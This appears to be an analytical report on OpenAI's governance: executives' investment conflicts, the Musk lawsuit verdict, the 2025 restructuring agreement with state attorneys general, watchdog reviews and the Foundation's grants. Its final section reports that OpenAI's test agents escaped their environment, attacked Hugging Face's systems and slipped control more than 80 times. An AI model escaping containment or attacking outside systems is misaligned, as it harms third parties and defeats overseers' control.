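Altman was more directly involved in the Reddit deal. In May 2024, OpenAI and Reddit agreed to a $200 million content partnership, which he helped negotiate while holding a large stake in Reddit. If news of such a deal raised Reddit's share price by 5%, a $600 million stake would gain $30 million.

Altman said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He added that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

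If the directors knew about Altman's shares when they asked him to take part, he did not conceal the conflict. But negotiating the deal is not a recusal in the usual sense, because a negotiator decides what to ask for and what to concede, and a board that sees only the finished terms may not know what else was available. Altman's testimony also does not establish whether OpenAI paid a fair price for the data.

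OpenAI now has annual disclosure forms and an audit committee to oversee them. The earlier board apparently had much less information. The *Journal* reported that the directors who sought Altman's departure in 2023 were worried by the "little they knew" about his investments, a passage that the House Oversight Committee quoted to him.

If that is accurate, it is the best evidence of non-disclosure so far. However, it became public through journalists rather than a board document. WilmerHale's published summary gives a breakdown of trust as the cause, without indicating whether Altman's investments contributed to it.

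### Cerebras and Brockman's divided interests

According to Reuters, Molo questioned Altman about a $10 billion deal with Cerebras, while the watchdogs' *OpenAI Report Card* gives the contract's value as $20 billion. The larger figure has better support. In the prospectus for its share sale, dated May 13, 2026, Cerebras told investors that the deal was worth more than $20 billion and that OpenAI had agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing equipment. A company can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus, so Cerebras had a strong reason to get the figure right.

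Altman's stake in Cerebras was small, at $3.2 million. Even if it had tripled in value, the gain would have been under 1% of his holding in Helion. The contract also had an ordinary business purpose. Cerebras says its chips run many AI models up to 15 times faster than leading systems built on graphics processors. The cloud company AWS began a partnership with Cerebras two months after the OpenAI deal became public.

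Brockman's position deserves more attention than Altman's here. He testified that he had owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). In a takeover, OpenAI would have paid its own president for his shares. The article does not say how many he owned or whether he joined those discussions.

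The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo also held Cerebras equity when OpenAI signed the contract, about two months after OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California. It gives no amount. It calls the Cerebras, Helion and Sierra ties "a pattern of self-dealing," which goes further than its evidence. Its only new fact about Sierra is that Taylor's company is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner," and it identifies no discount or other favorable term.

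Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's investments, which was then worth $10 million. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, heard about it from Altman and warned Musk by email that Brockman might have "greater allegiance to Sam as a result." Musk forwarded the warning to Brockman with two question marks. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

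Musk was still a director of OpenAI in 2017, so at least one board member knew of the arrangement. That weakens any claim that Altman kept it from everyone, although a remark to another director's financial manager is much less than formal disclosure to a board.

The gift matters because a contract involving a conflict of interest is safest when directors with no stake in it approve it. Brockman was still on the board in late 2022, when Altman asked it to explore working with Helion. If the family office was invested in Helion, Brockman stood to gain from the partnership too. He testified that he also has a stake in Helion, but the report of his testimony doesn't give the date he acquired it. A careful board would have treated him as having a conflict of interest over Helion either way, and its minutes should show whether it did.

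Brockman's stake in OpenAI itself is far larger, at almost $30 billion, and gives him a strong personal interest in the company's value. Musk's lawyers argued that such incentives led Brockman to support Altman and the for-profit structure.

### A verdict on timing

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for filing his lawsuit (Fortune, 2026), so it did not decide whether any of these deals was improper. Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, seeking $150 billion in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

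The jury's finding was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed with the jury, dismissed the claims in court and said a short written ruling would follow, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Because they found the claims were late, the jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

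OpenAI won the case, but the verdict did not establish that its leaders' investments were proper. The testimony remains useful to regulators, whose claims would have their own deadlines. Altman and Brockman answered a hostile lawyer's questions under oath, so their admissions are much stronger evidence than the 2025 press reports.

The California coalition tried to use this evidence before the trial ended. On May 6, two days after Brockman began testifying about his finances, it wrote to Attorney General Bonta, asking him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. The coalition argued that OpenAI might lack safeguards against self-dealing and asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, according to the summary of the letter in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Altman's testimony about Helion and Reddit, which would have supported its argument better,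 came later.

### Requests to Congress's witness and the securities regulator

The House inquiry began with a letter to Altman on May 8 from James Comer, the Republican chairman of the Oversight Committee. Comer wrote that his committee was examining whether money from nonprofits had gone into start-ups to inflate their value, and that the results might lead to legislation. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee from one of OpenAI's senior lawyers, all documents about the audit committee since 2015, and every policy on directors' and officers' conflicts of interest, with a deadline of May 22.

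Comer's concern about donated money doesn't fit the Helion proposal very well. OpenAI's nonprofit had only $14 million in assets at the end of 2024, so a $500 million investment would almost certainly have come from the company and its investors. The price would still have mattered to the nonprofit, which owns a large part of the company.

He presented no new evidence and relied on press reports, some of them about the trial. The documents he requested could still be valuable. Audit committee minutes might show when Altman disclosed each stake, who considered the Helion and Cerebras deals, and whether the committee ever turned down a transaction. He did not ask for the contracts or for competing offers, which an investigator would need to judge whether the terms were fair.

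On May 12, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings with particular care before the company sold shares to the public, and accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest," according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They sent the letter on the day Altman testified, so they are very unlikely to have drawn on his answers.

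The attorneys general worried mainly about public employees' pensions. Many pension funds invest through pooled funds that hold shares in every large listed company. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) quotes them as saying that the states would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's stock if it became one of those companies. They wanted OpenAI to publicly disclose its conflicts of interest, important relationships and dealings with executives. The larger group of 42 attorneys general investigating OpenAI is concerned with harm to users, not these investments.

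The California coalition of unions and foundations made a request similar to that of the Republican attorneys general in Fortune that July. It argued that ordinary investors would bear the cost if OpenAI's duties to its charity and its shareholders conflicted.

The SEC can require a company to disclose its executives' dealings, but it does not judge whether a charity's directors were loyal to the charity. The cover of Cerebras's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor determined whether the document is truthful or complete. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the SEC by fully disclosing Altman's holdings in its filings without resolving whether the nonprofit's directors were loyal to it.

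The SEC declined to comment on the attorneys general's letter. OpenAI confidentially submitted its first papers for the share sale on June 8, according to The Next Web (2026), so outsiders could not check what it had disclosed. In October the *OpenAI Report Card* cited the House investigation and the letter to the SEC but reported no findings from either.

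## The October 2025 agreement and the watchdogs' review a year later

Most of the evidence about outside investments emerged after the attorneys general had decided how to handle the restructuring. On October 27, 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office agreed not to object to it if OpenAI kept a list of commitments (California Attorney General, 2025). One of Bonta's senior lawyers signed the six-page memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a similar statement the next day. By Not For Private Gain's count, OpenAI made twenty commitments, and they are nearly the same in both states.

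### What OpenAI promised

The nonprofit controls the PBC through special shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, its board has the "sole power" to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove directors, but that power isn't described as "sole" because other shareholders can remove them too. Not For Private Gain explained in November 2025 that the PBC's certificate allows those shareholders to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

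Such a vote would be hard to win at first. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the nonprofit has 26% of the votes, and holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote against it. If sales of new shares reduced the nonprofit's holding to 15%, about 78% of the other shares would be enough. Shareholders could then remove a director they considered too cautious, but the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

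The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end its control. It would have to warn Bonta first if that counted as a change of control, and defend the decision as good for the mission. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most other kinds of shares that vote on directors.

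The PBC's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. If delaying a model for three months would cost shareholders $2 billion but reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack, the directors may not count that loss against the delay. They could, however, argue that the mission needs the money. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not clearly extend to other areas where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

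The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director but can attend all the PBC board's meetings. The committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety. It has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" on paper, but said that in practice much would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI.

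Kolter was then the only nonprofit director who was not also on the PBC's board. Both states wanted a second within a year, but their wording differs. The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two such directors, including Kolter. The California memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" means as of October 2025, an existing director had to leave the PBC's board, but if it means as of the deadline, OpenAI could appoint a new nonprofit director instead.

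Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach it, so a company employee helps instruct the charity's directors on when to put the charity first. A lawyer from the operating company also signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

The California memorandum does not give the size of the nonprofit's stake, and the 26% figure comes from OpenAI's announcement. Bonta relied on a representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum does not guarantee that the nonprofit will keep any particular percentage, so later share sales can dilute its stake.

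The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move out of California. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change, but he has no veto and would have to go to court to stop it. A sale of shares to the public requires this notice only if it involves one of those changes. OpenAI also agreed to regular meetings with his office and a public report at least once a year on the PBC's progress toward the mission. Disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco.

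### The outcome of each demand

The watchdogs wanted different things, so no agreement could have satisfied them all. In April 2025, according to Fortune, the California coalition was asking for fair market value for the nonprofit's assets, while Not For Private Gain cared more about who would oversee AGI development. Public Citizen wanted the company to buy its independence from the nonprofit, which Not For Private Gain wanted to prevent.

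| Demand | Main supporters | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring | California coalition, Public Citizen, Not For Private Gain | OpenAI dropped its first plan and completed a revised one | Partly met |
| A full, independent valuation | California coalition | Jennings hired a financial adviser but did not publish a valuation | Partly met |
| An independent charity to hold the assets | Public Citizen, California coalition | The existing nonprofit kept them | Refused |
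| Keep the profit caps | *The OpenAI Files* | OpenAI removed them and gave the nonprofit shares and a warrant | Refused |
| Real control by the nonprofit | Not For Private Gain, *The OpenAI Files* | The nonprofit appoints directors and can block unsafe releases, but no longer manages the business | Partly met |

Stopping the December 2024 plan was a substantial success, because the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain called the final version a substantial improvement on that plan but still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission.

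Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They may be right, but they did not mention Moelis & Company, the adviser Jennings had hired. In her announcement, Jennings did not include Moelis's conclusions or say whether the firm had given an opinion on fairness. Moelis may have produced the independent valuation the coalition had asked for, but if so, it is not available outside government.

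The attorneys general refused to move the assets to an independent charity. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that the new structure had "a bazillion conflicts of interest." The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that other nonprofits and foundations were also worried about the Foundation's independence. One reason to leave the nonprofit attached to the company was that a separate charity with only shares could not have stopped an unsafe model. But the attorneys general could have moved most of the money and left the power over safety where it was, much as Aguilar and Bracy had proposed in July 2025.

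The removal of the profit caps matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. Obsolete cites an estimate, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. With its current stake, the nonprofit would receive about $8 trillion before any dilution or warrant. The Midas Project wrote on the day of the announcement that OpenAI "may be one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history." That judgment depends on profits of this size, which OpenAI may never earn.

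The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for a larger stake on different grounds. He thought control alone should entitle the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, before counting its claim to profits above the caps. This would be more convincing if the nonprofit had sold its control. It gave up direct management of the business, which deserved some payment, but it kept the power to appoint the board.

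The warrant makes up for some of the loss but creates an incentive to favor speed. The share price must rise tenfold to trigger it, which takes average growth of about 17% a year for 15 years. Suppose the price has risen ninefold with a few months left, and the safety committee is considering whether to delay an important model. A delay could cost the committee's own charity a great deal of money. The rule on safety decisions forbids the committee to consider this, but its members might find it hard to ignore. Not For Private Gain warned about this incentive.

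The demand for nonprofit control is the hardest to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Public Citizen's Robert Weissman calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence has since come from Kolter, who testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that his committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. He was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that the dates and reasons were unknown.

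The nonprofit lost its authority over AGI. Microsoft's license no longer excludes AGI, so the nonprofit can't simply decide to keep AGI off the market. It now has only its general powers over safety and appointments.

The promise of a mostly independent PBC board also depends on a generous definition of independence, under which the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise his or her judgment. Obsolete counted eight PBC directors in October 2025 and thought that four of them, Sam Altman and the three whose outside businesses the watchdogs had criticized, might not qualify as independent. Without those four, the board would be one independent director short of a majority.

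### Whether the complaints changed the outcome

The coalition's leaders have claimed a lot of credit, but the order of events supports only part of their claim. Aguilar and Bracy's article is headlined "We got California to intervene." In a May 2026 press release published by the Economic Security Project, the coalition called itself "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation and credited that investigation with making OpenAI abandon its first plan.

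| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9, 2024 | Public Citizen first writes to Bonta |
| About April 2024 | Bonta's investigation begins, counting back from his later statement |
| September 2024 | Reuters reports that OpenAI plans to end the nonprofit's control |
| October 9, 2024 | Jennings opens her review |
| December 6, 2024 | Bonta's office writes to OpenAI about its charitable assets |
| February 2025 | Press reports that OpenAI may give the nonprofit special voting rights |
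| April 9, 2025 | The California coalition sends its petition |
| Late April 2025 | Not For Private Gain publishes its open letter |
| May 5, 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control |
| October 28, 2025 | The restructuring closes |

Bonta's office had written to OpenAI four months before the April petition, so the petition cannot have started his investigation. The coalition may have influenced him before his office wrote to OpenAI. CalMatters wrote in October 2025 that coalition members had been pressing the attorneys general for more than a year.

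Public Citizen has the better claim to have come first, but it is hard to explain why Bonta's investigation would have started in April 2024. In Bonta's statement, the California Department of Justice describes investigating OpenAI's "initial plan to restructure," which the press did not report until months after that date. Either Bonta already had an inquiry open, perhaps because of Weissman's letters, or he rounded up when he said it had lasted a year and a half. If he rounded up, the press reports of September 2024 are at least as likely as the letters to have prompted him. Those reports prompted Jennings, who said she acted "in reaction to news" of the plan.

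OpenAI's reversal on May 5 came 26 days after the coalition's petition and less than two weeks after the open letter. OpenAI said it had listened to civic leaders and both attorneys general, which gives some indirect support to the idea that the watchdogs influenced the decision. But "civic leaders" could include many people, and a company would rather appear responsive than coerced by regulators. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI described "nearly a year" of constructive dialogue with the two offices, according to Virginia Business. Those talks would have begun around the end of 2024, well before the petition. Jennings credited only Bonta and herself with prompting the change.

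OpenAI also had a business reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. According to a *Financial Times* report that Not For Private Gain cites, OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit in February 2025, partly to fend off Elon Musk's takeover bid. Company founders often use such powers to protect their position. The Class N shares also protect against a takeover, since a buyer could acquire most of the ordinary shares and still be unable to appoint a director. So OpenAI was already considering something like the final arrangement two months before the petition.

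If any outside group influenced the text, it was probably Not For Private Gain. OpenAI promised to keep its 2018 Charter, including the commitment to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI. Not For Private Gain had listed that commitment among the safeguards at risk, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions also addresses one of the group's main concerns. The attorneys general refused, however, to require the independent charity that Public Citizen and the coalition wanted. Even so, most of these terms preserve parts of OpenAI's old structure, and a competent state lawyer could have found them there without help.

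In September 2025, the attorneys general themselves wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT and said that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. That letter may explain the emphasis on safety in the final terms just as well as any petition does.

OpenAI was lobbying on the other side, and Bonta's decision followed "a heavy lobbying campaign," according to the Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). OpenAI executives had reportedly told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it could not restructure, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if sued. The memorandum's first commitment is to keep the headquarters in California, and its introduction refers repeatedly to jobs and tax revenue. These passages are direct evidence that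 the state's economic interests also mattered in the negotiations. The memorandum contains no comparable passages about the watchdogs.

There is good evidence that the attorneys general made OpenAI change its plan, because Jennings claimed this and OpenAI partly acknowledged it. The watchdogs probably helped by supplying legal arguments and keeping the matter in the news. In the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, the coalition commended Bonta "for listening to our concerns," but a group that hopes to persuade an official again has reason to praise him. His office's internal records could show whether the complaints changed anyone's mind.

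### Two letters to Bonta in May 2026

The coalition wrote to Bonta again on May 6, 2026, during the Musk trial. It asked him for an independent valuation and to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and compliance with the memorandum were sufficient to prevent conflicts of interest. It cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

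Aguilar said in the press release that OpenAI might have withheld important facts when it sought Bonta's agreement. This was the most promising point legally, because Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI had told his office that no investor influenced the choice of directors, and the messages showed otherwise, Bonta could argue that he was no longer bound by his promise. But the trial evidence does not show what OpenAI gave Bonta in 2025, and his investigators may have read the same messages a year before the public did.

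In late May, the coalition sent another letter, about OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which several OpenAI leaders had invested. It asked Bonta to obtain the relevant documents and find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the October memorandum, so it could not have disclosed a signed agreement then, though it might have known that one was coming.

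The coalition also argued that the investments triggered section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets procedures for approving a charity's self-dealing transactions. A court would first have to decide whether that section covers a Delaware nonprofit and whether a contract made by the company counts as the nonprofit's own.

Bonta does not appear to have reopened the agreement. Aguilar and Bracy wrote on July 22 that his office, in response to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They did not say what it was about. The coalition's letters could have contributed to it, but so could complaints about ChatGPT's effects on children.

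### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared in October 2026, a year after the agreement. It seems to be the work of the California coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, because it refers to the coalition's May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own. It grades OpenAI by subject, based on its own reading of what the law and the memorandum require, and summarizes each grade in a sentence. The coalition is a campaign group that had opposed the restructuring from the start, but most of the verdicts come with links to sources. OpenAI has apparently not replied in public, though its leaders' testimony bears on some of the claims.

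The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for board governance but "not the intent." The Foundation had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. He became the second of eleven directors to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The numbers are right, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's wording. It is less clear whether it satisfies California's, because he was not a "current" director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. On the stricter reading, OpenAI still owed Bonta a director who had left the PBC's board. The coalition did not raise this. It treated a new appointment as sufficient, as did Not For Private Gain, which had asked in November 2025 for a new director with relevant expertise.

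Christiano's background also counts against the suggestion that his appointment was mainly a public relations move. OpenAI may have timed it to limit criticism of its safety record, but Christiano knows the subject. He and Kolter can't outvote the other nine directors, but they can object. A charity's directors can also generally go to court over its management, which outside groups usually can't.

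More broadly, the coalition complains that a board with so much overlap won't put the mission first. The memorandum allows the overlap, so this criticizes Bonta's agreement as much as OpenAI. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thought the nonprofit directors' legal duty to the mission lessened the problem, because an attorney general can enforce it. But enforcing it requires evidence of why the directors made a decision, and their discussions are private. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

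The coalition's verdict on safety is less reliable. It wrote that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and had dismantled safety teams "since" the agreement. The coalition took the first claim from Fortune, but only the summary of the mission on a tax return changed. The memorandum protects the legal purpose in the nonprofit's certificate. One of the four teams the coalition names, Superalignment, closed in 2024, more than a year before the agreement. OpenAI never promised Bonta to keep any particular team.

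The coalition also wrote that the memorandum requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" its safety committee, but it contains no such clause. It requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If Kolter asked for ten full-time researchers and the PBC refused after the board had backed him, the PBC would be in breach. If the board never asked for anyone, the PBC would not be in breach, though the nonprofit's directors might be neglecting their own duties.

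The underlying concern about staffing is still reasonable. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found public evidence of hires for grants and general operations but none for oversight of the PBC. The committee's part-time directors oversee a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." That makes sense as a description of who does the daily work, but it leaves out the committee's power to overrule the company, one of the main things the attorneys general had obtained.

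OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published guide to deciding when a model is safe to release, has the same gap. When Not For Private Gain reviewed it, the current version still dated from April 2025, before the agreement, so it did not mention the committee's right to stop a release that the framework would allow.

Not For Private Gain's review is a better guide to compliance than the *OpenAI Report Card* because it goes through the twenty commitments one at a time. The group judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It saw possible breaches of three, which concern safety decisions, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of PBC directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, including the first annual report, which OpenAI had not yet published. The group found no definite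 breach, but it had too little information to be sure about more than half of the commitments.

### The Foundation's charitable work

More is public about the OpenAI Foundation's giving. In December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It later announced another $9.5 million for groups that use AI and said it would invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas including health and the economic effects of AI.

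The first grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend the money on rent, salaries or software. That counts against Obsolete's May 2025 prediction that the nonprofit would mostly buy OpenAI's services for governments and other nonprofits. The later grants to groups that use AI could bring the company more customers, but the total is small.

Not For Private Gain approved of the Foundation's priorities and several of its hires, but thought the Foundation was moving too slowly. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, about five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive by September. The $1 billion it planned to spend was around half a percent of its stake, which was then worth almost $200 billion. At that pace, it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it promised when the restructuring closed.

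A private foundation of the same size would have to spend about $10 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so that rule does not apply to it, and the memorandum sets no minimum. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is also in shares of a company that is not yet listed, so raising $10 billion a year might be difficult. But OpenAI's own forecasts strengthen the criticism. Altman said in 2026 that he expected the company to have something he would call AGI by the end of the year, and a charity that believed this would have good reason to spend quickly.

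The group's other concern was whether the Foundation or OpenAI's company should pay. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with company money. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have made the same contribution, the Foundation's payment saved the company's shareholders money, and the Foundation's share of that saving was only about a quarter.

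### California's lawsuit of November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. In November, Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC, accusing them of making deceptive safety claims and developing AI models that could endanger the public, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

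The California Department of Justice brought the lawsuit under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order to end the danger. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that they had escaped, and that it has since refused to give his office detailed information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

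These claims would apply equally to a developer that had never been a charity. The complaint says that OpenAI, "like any business," has a duty to develop AI safely. The Foundation is a defendant, but the lawsuit is not about charitable assets or private gain.

The memorandum did not prevent the lawsuit, because both sides had reserved their rights in other cases. Bonta could also have tried to enforce the memorandum, since OpenAI had promised to put the mission first on safety. To win, he would probably have needed evidence of why the directors acted as they did. Careless testing would not by itself show that they had put shareholders first, since it could have many causes, including poor engineering. Under consumer law, he can focus on whether what OpenAI told the public was true.

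The facts could still matter to charity law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and the watchdogs had been saying something similar for two years. OpenAI has called the attack a potential "warning shot" and said that the nonprofit's safety committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs and, if so, what it did. Because the Foundation is a defendant, Bonta's lawyers can demand the committee's records for the months before the attack.
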